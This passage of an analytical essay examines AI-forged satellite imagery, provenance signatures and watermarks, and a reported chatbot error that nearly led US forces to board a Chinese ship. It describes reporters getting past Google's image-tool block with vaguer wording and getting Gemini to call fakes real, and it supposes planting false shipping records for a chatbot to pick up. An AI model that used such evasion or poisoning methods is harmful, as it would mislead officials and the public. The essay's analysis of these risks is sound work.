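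Korda's version is easier to defend because half of it concerns real strikes. A Pakistani officer who knows India has just bombed Nur Khan has good reason to take a story about Kirana Hills seriously. The phrase "third-party" fits less well, because the Arma III clip came from a Pakistani government account and India's ruling party shared a montage of supposed Indian strikes that actually showed Iranian missiles hitting an Israeli airbase.

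Wan gives too little support for "easily". He points to the false broadcasts and to the resources that India's military used to counter them. The *Times of India* report that he cites puts this at 15 per cent of the military's time, an estimate by General Anil Chauhan, the chief of defence staff. Losing that much time leaves a staff with less for working out what the enemy is doing. But the figure is one official's estimate, and it suggests that the military recognised much of the material as fake. Wan also warns that future efforts could "more successfully obfuscate battlefield realities", which suggests that these efforts had limited success.

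There is no public evidence that any fake changed a military or nuclear decision in those four days. The nearest thing to a nuclear signal came from Pakistan's military, which said on 10 May that the prime minister had called a meeting of the National Command Authority, the body that oversees the nuclear arsenal. The defence minister, Khawaja Asif, who had believed the false Israeli threat in 2016, then denied that any meeting was scheduled. Real strikes on air bases earlier that day are enough to explain the military's announcement.

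Most of the false claims also concerned things at least one government could check for itself. Pakistan could look at Karachi port and count its own JF-17s, and India knew whether its navy had fired. Forged evidence that the other side was preparing nuclear weapons for use would have been much harder to dismiss. SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) says India attacked bases with likely nuclear roles, "but both sides took steps to avoid escalation".

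None of this proves that the danger was small. Cabinet discussions are secret, and a minister under pressure from an angry public may not know which broadcasts angered them. The Center for the Study of Organized Hate asserts that online disinformation "fed into real-world escalation", but it does not identify any decision that disinformation changed. Khan and colleagues say they did not try to measure the effect on public opinion. False reports of victory may even have made it easier to stop fighting, as Hersman suggested of the 2019 crisis.

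### Why satellite images carry authority

Satellite pictures have often exposed official falsehoods. The Reuters Institute's *Truth is the casualty* reports that after India said it had bombed a militant camp in Pakistan in 2019, Reuters found the buildings "virtually unchanged" from an April 2018 photograph. The investigative group Bellingcat used dated images from Google Earth to show that Russia's defence ministry had faked satellite images about the downing of flight MH17 over Ukraine in 2014.

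Jake Godin of Bellingcat says in NPR's *Google pauses AI satellite images, after fears of deepfakes in the sky* (2026) that investigators treated satellite images as "a safe bet" because they came from a few companies and institutions and, for a long time, few people could fake them. Most people have little idea what a satellite image should look like. Symeon Papadopoulos, who researches media verification, told the German broadcaster DW that if a forger changes a small detail, "most likely nobody will notice".

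Forgers who use AI usually alter a genuine image of the right place, using an image model to add a crater, smoke or a missile launcher. The model leaves most of the picture unchanged and matches the new object to the existing light and camera angle. Roads, coastlines and rooftops still match any map, so the picture passes the usual first check, which is whether it shows the place it is said to show.

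People used this method repeatedly during the US and Israeli war with Iran in 2026. The *Tehran Times*, a state-linked newspaper, posted before-and-after pictures of "an American radar" in Qatar that an Iranian drone had supposedly destroyed. The post had over 950,000 views. DW's *Fact check* (2026) found that the "before" picture was a Google Earth image of a US naval base in Bahrain, dated 10 February 2025, and that AI had produced the damage in the "after" picture. Iran had in fact attacked the Bahrain base, and genuine satellite images from Planet Labs and Airbus showed damage there. As with the Rafale photographs, the fake picture did not mean that the event was invented.

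Another account posed as the Chinese satellite company MizarVision and posted an image of a burning refinery in Qatar with nearly identical plumes of smoke. Nothing public suggests that these pictures affected military decisions, and the United States had little need to rely on a newspaper's X account to learn the condition of its own base.

### The Google Earth image generator

On 30 July 2026 Google made the method available to anyone with a web browser. Google Earth users could zoom in on a place, press "Create image" and type in what to change. The program used the current map view as the base for the new image. Google's suggested subjects were parks, bike lanes and ancient Pompeii.

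The Dutch investigator Henk van Ess asked Google's satellite image editor for images of a nuclear plant in Iran and a bomb crater beside a hospital in Gaza, and the tool blocked none of his requests. Axios' *Google yanks satellite image editor after deepfake outcry* describes images its reporter made of Iranian missile sites and a cratered American air base. Google said that it blocked harmful topics, but BBC Verify got past the block with vaguer wording. The company withdrew the tool on 31 July while it worked on "stronger guardrails".

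The Federation of American Scientists, a research group that tracks nuclear arsenals, published the objections most relevant to nuclear weapons. Its article *Google Introduces Deepfake Satellite Imagery* (2026) puts a fake Russian missile silo, made with Google's tool, beside a real one and invites readers to tell them apart. The article expects such images to cause panic and sway opinion quickly, and to help governments deny what they have done. For example, a military accused of bombing a school could publish a picture of the school intact. The article does not claim that fake images are likely to start wars or influence targeting by themselves.

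The article also warns that people will stop trusting genuine images, a form of the liar's dividend. Independent analysts find and count missile silos largely from public pictures. If a state under suspicion can dismiss those pictures as fake, the public loses one of its few checks on what governments say about their arsenals. A government could also press a mapping company to edit a new silo out of its images convincingly, whereas today the company would blur the site and draw attention to it. The article acknowledges that this would not fool another country's military intelligence, which matters here because military intelligence informs nuclear decisions.

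### Signatures

The main standard for recording a file's provenance is C2PA, which Malwarebytes describes as the one that the wider AI industry has settled on. For a photograph it works like this:

1. **Signing at capture.** The camera computes a hash, a short string of characters that comes out completely different if anyone alters even one pixel. It puts the hash in a record, along with details such as the time and the device, and signs the record with a secret key that it holds in its hardware.
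2. **Recording edits.** When someone crops or brightens the picture in compatible software, the program adds a new record of the change, links it to the old one, and signs a fresh hash with its own key.
3. **Checking.** The viewer's software computes the hash again and compares it with the signed one. It then uses a public key, the counterpart of the secret one, to confirm who signed, and checks that a recognised authority vouches for that key.

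A satellite company can sign its images in a similar way. A valid signature proves that the file has not changed since the key holder signed it, but not that the picture is genuine. The Federation of American Scientists says that a Dutch company once sold it a doctored image of Volkel Air Base, and the company's signature on that image would still have been valid. Someone can also use a signing camera to photograph a fake image on a screen, or trick the camera itself. In 2025 Nikon revoked the certificates for one of its cameras after a user got it to sign a picture it had not taken.

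A missing digital signature is very weak evidence that a picture is fake, because most cameras do not sign their pictures and many websites strip signatures from uploaded files. If one genuine war picture in twenty carried a valid signature and no fake did, a missing signature would raise the odds of a fake by only about 5 per cent. If nineteen in twenty genuine pictures carried one, a missing signature would multiply those odds by twenty. Signatures will therefore help to expose fakes only once nearly everyone uses them, although a signed picture from a trusted company is already useful.

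### Watermarks

A watermark is a pattern that an AI tool hides in the pixels of the images it makes. Google's is called SynthID. It needs no attached record, so it should survive compression and screenshots, which a signature does not. A signature shows where a file came from, while SynthID shows only that one of Google's tools made or altered the picture. Images from other companies' generators don't contain SynthID.

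Both methods did badly on the Google Earth images. People shared them as screenshots, which don't carry the original's signed record. The watermark should have survived, and Google told anyone in doubt to ask its Gemini chatbot. But BOOM's *Can we trust Google Earth as evidence anymore?* reports that when van Ess ran his images through Google's checking tool, it found no SynthID watermark. The detection company Hive rated one of the fakes as 1 per cent likely to be AI, and BBC Verify got Gemini to call its fakes real.

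Google's SynthID watermark can sometimes expose a fake. AFP reported in *AI-Generated Fake Satellite Images Fuel Misinformation In US-Iran War* that it had found the watermark in a fake image of a bombed aircraft silhouette during the Iran war. A positive result is decent evidence that someone used a Google tool, but a negative result is nearly worthless. Someone could also discredit a real photograph by making a trivial edit with a Google tool, which would add the watermark.

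Few people will run the check. SynthID is invisible, as Emily Black, a computer scientist at New York University, told Hong (2026) in *Google quietly discontinues its Earth AI feature a day after its rollout*. A visible label might not be enough either. In her research on chatbot text, Black has found that ordinary disclaimers often fail to stop people from following bad advice.

### Checking against other satellites

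Analysts have more success checking whether the event left traces elsewhere. They first search dated archives for the original picture. In the Bahrain case, every parked vehicle was exactly where it had been in February 2025, which is nearly impossible for a photograph taken a year later. Then they look for mistakes inside the image, such as cloned smoke, walls that change shape or coordinates that make no sense.

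The strongest check is a second image of the same place from a different company's satellite, taken soon after the supposed event. A forger who alters a picture on X cannot easily alter the images in Planet Labs' and Airbus's own archives. Radar satellites can see through cloud and at night, and heat-sensing satellites pick up large fires, so an image of a burning oil field would be very suspicious if they had detected no heat there. Analysts can also work out from a satellite's orbit whether it was overhead at the stated time.

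These checks take time, because a satellite has to pass over the site and a company has to release the picture. In the spring of 2026, Planet withheld its images of the Middle East at the request of the Trump administration, and other companies restricted theirs. The companies wanted to keep anyone from using the images to choose targets, but the restrictions also left journalists with fewer real images to compare a fake against.

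Governments with their own satellites are much better placed to authenticate images, since they receive them directly and do not have to wonder whether someone altered a screenshot. A state that buys most of its satellite images depends on the same companies as journalists do. The public is worse off than either kind of government. If a convincing fake image of Kirana Hills in flames had appeared on 10 May 2025, Pakistan's government could have telephoned the site, while Pakistani viewers might have waited days for a satellite image they had reason to believe.

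## False reports inside intelligence and warning systems

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, US forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of an intelligence report that was wrong. CNN broke the story on 18 September in Lillis and Cohen's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (2026). It relies on four people familiar with the episode, none of whom CNN named. By their account, events went like this:

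1. A Special Operations Command analyst asked an AI chatbot about intelligence relating to the ship's cargo manifest.
2. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence, such as intercepted communications, and wrongly identified the cargo as components for a nuclear weapons programme.
3. The analyst missed the mistake and used AI again to set the finding out as a standard intelligence report, which then circulated within the military.
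4. Commanders believed the report and prepared to intercept the ship. Two of the sources said that armed personnel were getting ready to board. One of those two and a third source said that aircraft were already in the air.
5. Just before the operation, officials looked at the underlying intelligence, discovered the chatbot's mistake and called the boarding off.

The ship continued its voyage, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*. CNN's sources described an error, with no sign of deliberate forgery, and nobody has reported a nuclear alert on either side. Still, commanders believed a false report and began to move forces because of it. Of the earlier cases, only the hoax call to Zardari in 2008 had a comparable effect on a country's armed forces. The correction came barely in time, so China never had a boarding to respond to.

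CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying, according to Schuler's *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (2026), so outsiders can't judge how bad the mistake was. Mistaking industrial pumps for nuclear equipment would be more forgivable than mistaking soya beans for it. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN. US Central Command, which runs American forces in the region, had no immediate comment, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026).

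One of CNN's sources said the report "almost started a war". Biddle (2026) goes further in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, writing that the incident could have led to human extinction. That seems overstated, because several large steps lie between boarding a cargo ship and firing a nuclear weapon.

US intelligence made a similar mistake without a chatbot in 1993, and the episode gives some idea of how China might have reacted. US officials wrongly believed that a Chinese container ship, the *Yinhe*, was taking chemical weapons ingredients to Iran. American forces shadowed it for weeks, until inspectors searched it in a Saudi port and found none of the chemicals. Beijing protested and demanded an apology, Washington refused, and the dispute went no further. The precedent is only partly reassuring, because an armed boarding at sea would have been more serious and China's navy is far stronger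 now.

In 2026, AI seems to have made the flawed analysis look more polished. Schuler notes that its familiar format apparently made it look like a conventional intelligence product. Readers may also have thought that intercepts and public records independently supported the same conclusion, when the chatbot had put them together.

A forger could exploit the same weakness. Someone who wanted the United States to stop a particular ship might only need to plant a false shipping record in a public source that the chatbot uses, without breaking into any classified system. Nobody has reported such a case. According to The Maritime Executive, CNN's sources said that comparable errors had happened before and that the US military has no standard joint guidelines for catching AI mistakes in target selection. The number of such errors is unknown, partly because uncaught errors aren't counted.

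### Satellites, radars and two false alarms

A forged file is much less useful against a missile warning system, which relies on physical measurements. US satellites detect infrared radiation from a rising missile's exhaust. Some minutes later, ground radars send out radio pulses and time the echoes from the missile or its warheads. Sunlight on a cloud can look like a missile to a satellite, but it won't produce a missile's echo on radar. The two kinds of sensor provide redundancy because a natural event or fault that causes a false detection in one will seldom cause one in the other.

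A deepfake posted online cannot by itself produce a missile track on a satellite or radar warning system, because the satellites detect heat and the radars detect reflected pulses. To make a track appear, an attacker would have to launch a real rocket or tamper with the sensors, the links that carry their data or the computers that process it.

Warning computers have produced a false attack by accident. On 9 November 1979, data from a training tape that simulated a Soviet attack entered the live US warning system. Screens at NORAD, the US-Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America, showed a massive Soviet missile strike. The Pentagon and Strategic Air Command, which controlled the US bombers and land-based missiles, saw it too. Fighters took off, and so did the president's emergency command plane, without him on board. Officers then contacted the satellite and radar stations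 directly, found that none had detected a launch, and ended the alarm after about six minutes.

The sensors worked correctly that day, but false data entered the computer that combined their reports. Several command centres agreed with one another because they were all looking at that computer's output. The officers solved the problem by checking the sensors themselves, much as officials in 2026 checked the intelligence behind the report on the ship.

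On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite warning system reported one American missile launch and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, had to assess the alarm before Soviet radars could have detected any missiles coming over the horizon. He judged it to be false, partly because he thought a real American attack would begin with far more than five missiles, and partly because he did not fully trust the new system. The satellites had apparently registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as missile exhaust.

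Petrov is a standard example of human judgment preventing a disaster, and SIPRI cites him as one in a June 2025 paper on military AI. He was right, but we can't infer from one good decision how often other officers would have made the same one. The Soviet Union had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier, and relations with Washington were very poor. An officer who expected an attack could have taken the same five signals for a real one.

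A deepfaked speech could affect a warning system by convincing officers that war is coming before any warning appears, even though it can't create satellite or radar signals itself. The forgery would then influence how officers interpret both the satellite and the radar, so the two readings would no longer be fully independent.

### When both checks fail together

The value of a second check depends heavily on that independence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two independent checks each let a false alarm through 1 time in 100. Both will fail 1 time in 10,000. Now add a shared fault, such as bad data in a computer that both rely on, which defeats them together 1 time in 500. The chance that both fail becomes

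1/500 + (499/500 × 1/10,000) ≈ 0.0021,

or about 1 in 476. That is about 21 times the original risk.

Adding a third check as good as the other two would leave the risk at about 1 in 500 if the same fault could defeat all three. Making that fault half as common would cut the risk almost in half, so it makes sense to look for faults the two checks share before adding a third.

If analysts at two agencies ask the same AI model the same question, they may well get the same wrong answer, and a commander who reads both reports will think one confirms the other. According to Schuler, CNN found that American military and intelligence organisations use different AI systems and safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying the results. The lack of a common standard is bad for quality control, but using different systems probably makes identical errors less common. If every office adopted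 one approved chatbot, the average report might improve, but the remaining errors might also become more alike.

### Advisers that are wrong or deceived

Concern about AI advisers predates today's chatbots. *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?*, published in 2018 by Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn of RAND, a US research organisation, drew on workshops with nuclear and AI specialists. Some thought AI would not be capable enough to matter much, some thought it should have no part in nuclear decisions, and others worried mainly that an enemy would subvert it with hacking or false data. On this view, an AI system that only gives advice can still be dangerous if the advice is wrong and a leader acts on it. Geist and Lohn also thought AI could make a mistaken war less likely by making intelligence analysis more accurate.

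Of the three positions, the idea that AI would be too weak to matter looks least plausible now. The other two have held up better, although the ship incident was an error that nobody deliberately caused.

*Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk*, a June 2025 SIPRI paper by Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer, explains how people can fail to catch bad advice from decision-support systems, software that organises data for commanders, predicts events or recommends actions. Even a system that only organises data can push a commander towards escalation, because its layout and wording affect how people interpret a situation. Users may also accept an output without examining it, a habit known as automation bias. They find it harder to challenge an output when they can't see how the system reached it, and harder still when time is short.

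Militaries had this problem long before language models. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen, after the system classified friendly aircraft as enemy missiles. Chatbots may make the problem worse because they answer in fluent prose. Defense One (2026) describes research from Wharton, the University of Pennsylvania's business school, in which people using language models spent less and less time checking the results. Some relied on the AI's judgment even when they knew it was wrong, which the researchers call "cognitive surrender". Trained analysts may check more carefully than the average user, though the analyst who reported on the ship evidently didn't check carefully enough.

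Chernavskikh and Palayer also distinguish puzzles, which have an answer in the data, from mysteries, which depend on what someone intends to do. AI can be very good at puzzles, such as predicting where a ballistic missile will land, but is less reliable on mysteries. The question about the cargo was a puzzle, though, and the chatbot still got it wrong. AI can fail on puzzles too when the data are incomplete or the model misreads them.

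Slovic and Lin's warning about human blind spots draws on Slovic's psychological research on "psychic numbing", in which people feel less for each victim as the number of victims grows. Psychic numbing is more relevant to a leader's decision to use nuclear weapons than to false reports. Overload matters more for false reports because officials need time to check them. Officials caught the error about the Chinese ship by looking closely at one report. In a war with China, they might face dozens of alarming reports in a morning, many of them true, and AI would let analysts write them faster.

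The time available to check a report also depends on how ready a country keeps its weapons to launch. Russia and the United States can launch some of their missiles within minutes. SIPRI notes that China and India typically store warheads apart from their launchers in peacetime. This gives them more time to discover that a report is false before they could fire. That extra time shrinks if a government starts putting warheads on missiles during a crisis.

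### The sceptical case

Governments are very unlikely to let a machine decide on a nuclear launch, according to the June 2026 essay in AI Frontiers. A provision of the US defence authorisation act for 2025 calls for a human in the loop on nuclear decisions. There has never been a war in which both sides used nuclear weapons, so developers have no record of one to train an AI system on. Political leaders also rarely give away power over their most important decisions, and authoritarian leaders are even less inclined to. The essay cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related procurement requests from China's military, none of which concerned nuclear decisions. (The most sensitive projects might not appear in published requests.)

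The essay also explains why nuclear forces have less use for AI than conventional forces do. Most nuclear targets are large, and planners choose them in advance. AI is more valuable for finding conventional targets such as a mobile drone launcher during a battle.

This is a good answer to the fear that AI will fire the weapons, but a weaker one to the danger from false reports. According to the essay, a leader is unlikely to blindly follow a machine's advice against their own judgment. But the commanders in the ship incident apparently thought they were reading an analyst's report and didn't know that its crucial finding came from a machine, so any distrust of AI they had could not protect them.

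The essay does say that AI is making *humans* more likely to start a nuclear war, partly through miscalculation. It mentions AI errors, political deepfakes that have misled heads of state, and Chinese war games that practise distorting what an opponent's AI perceives. It argues that overconfident people may be the greater danger. Before 1914, European leaders went to war sooner because they believed that railways and fast-firing artillery favoured the attacker. Leaders who think AI favours whoever strikes first could make the same mistake.

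The essay also cites speed as a reason. It puts the usual time for verifying a missile attack and choosing a response at 15 to 30 minutes. Hypersonic glide weapons, which can manoeuvre to avoid detection until late in their flight, could cut this to less than ten. The essay favours focusing arms control on these weapons rather than on the prospect of an AI ordering a launch. Such arms control would also help against false reports, because checking a report takes time, whether by phoning a radar station or rereading a cargo manifest.

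### Labels, tracing and a ban on AI in warning

Within days of CNN's story, three senior Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, called for independent investigations by inspectors general into the ship incident and into reports that an AI targeting system had used outdated geographical data in the strike on Minab. IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) quotes their demand for standards ensuring that "no disseminated intelligence product contains AI-generated errors". No standard could achieve that, just as none has eliminated human errors. The investigations may be more useful, because the senators also asked whether there had been other serious failures that the public never heard about. The answer would give a first idea of how common such failures are.

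One proposal is to label intelligence that comes from AI. This would be a modest extension of US intelligence rules, which already require analysts to describe their sources and to separate evidence from their own judgments. A general label such as "AI-assisted" would do little good because it would soon appear on nearly every report and people would stop noticing it. The label has to identify the specific claim that came from AI. A label such as "A chatbot identified the cargo and no analyst has confirmed it" would probably have prompted someone to check before the aircraft took off.

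Tracing each claim to its original source would do more. A reader could then check whether the manifest supports the conclusion, and would notice if two reports relied on the same document. However, many readers aren't cleared to see the most secret sources, and even a complete trail can lead to a forged document. Tracing would have caught the chatbot's mistake, but someone would still need to authenticate a planted shipping record, which is as hard as authenticating a forged satellite image.

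The most restrictive proposal is to keep AI out of nuclear warning altogether. Erin Dumbacher, a nuclear security specialist, argued for this in *Foreign Affairs* in December 2025, in an article on how deepfakes and AI errors could mislead leaders about an attack. She seems right when it comes to judging whether an attack is under way. AI has no real nuclear missile attacks to learn from, a false alarm could be catastrophic, and people would have little time to question the AI's answer.

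A complete ban is harder to justify for simpler tasks. Software that recognises sunlight on clouds might have prevented Petrov's false alarm, and an independent radar could catch many of its mistakes. Governments also have reasons to experiment. CNA's *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations* (2023) expected the United States, Russia and China all to explore nuclear uses of AI as they modernise their forces. A narrower rule would let AI help process one sensor's data but bar the same system from processing the other sensor's data or combining the two into a verdict.

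Even a complete ban on AI in missile warning would not have stopped the report on the Chinese ship, which came through ordinary intelligence. The Pentagon is trying to speed up its use of AI in that kind of intelligence work. SIPRI's paper suggests training people to challenge AI recommendations and cross-check them against other sources and systems. For operations against another nuclear power, commanders could also require a named officer to read the original evidence before any forces move. In the case of the Chinese ship, officials read it only when the boarding party was already getting ready.
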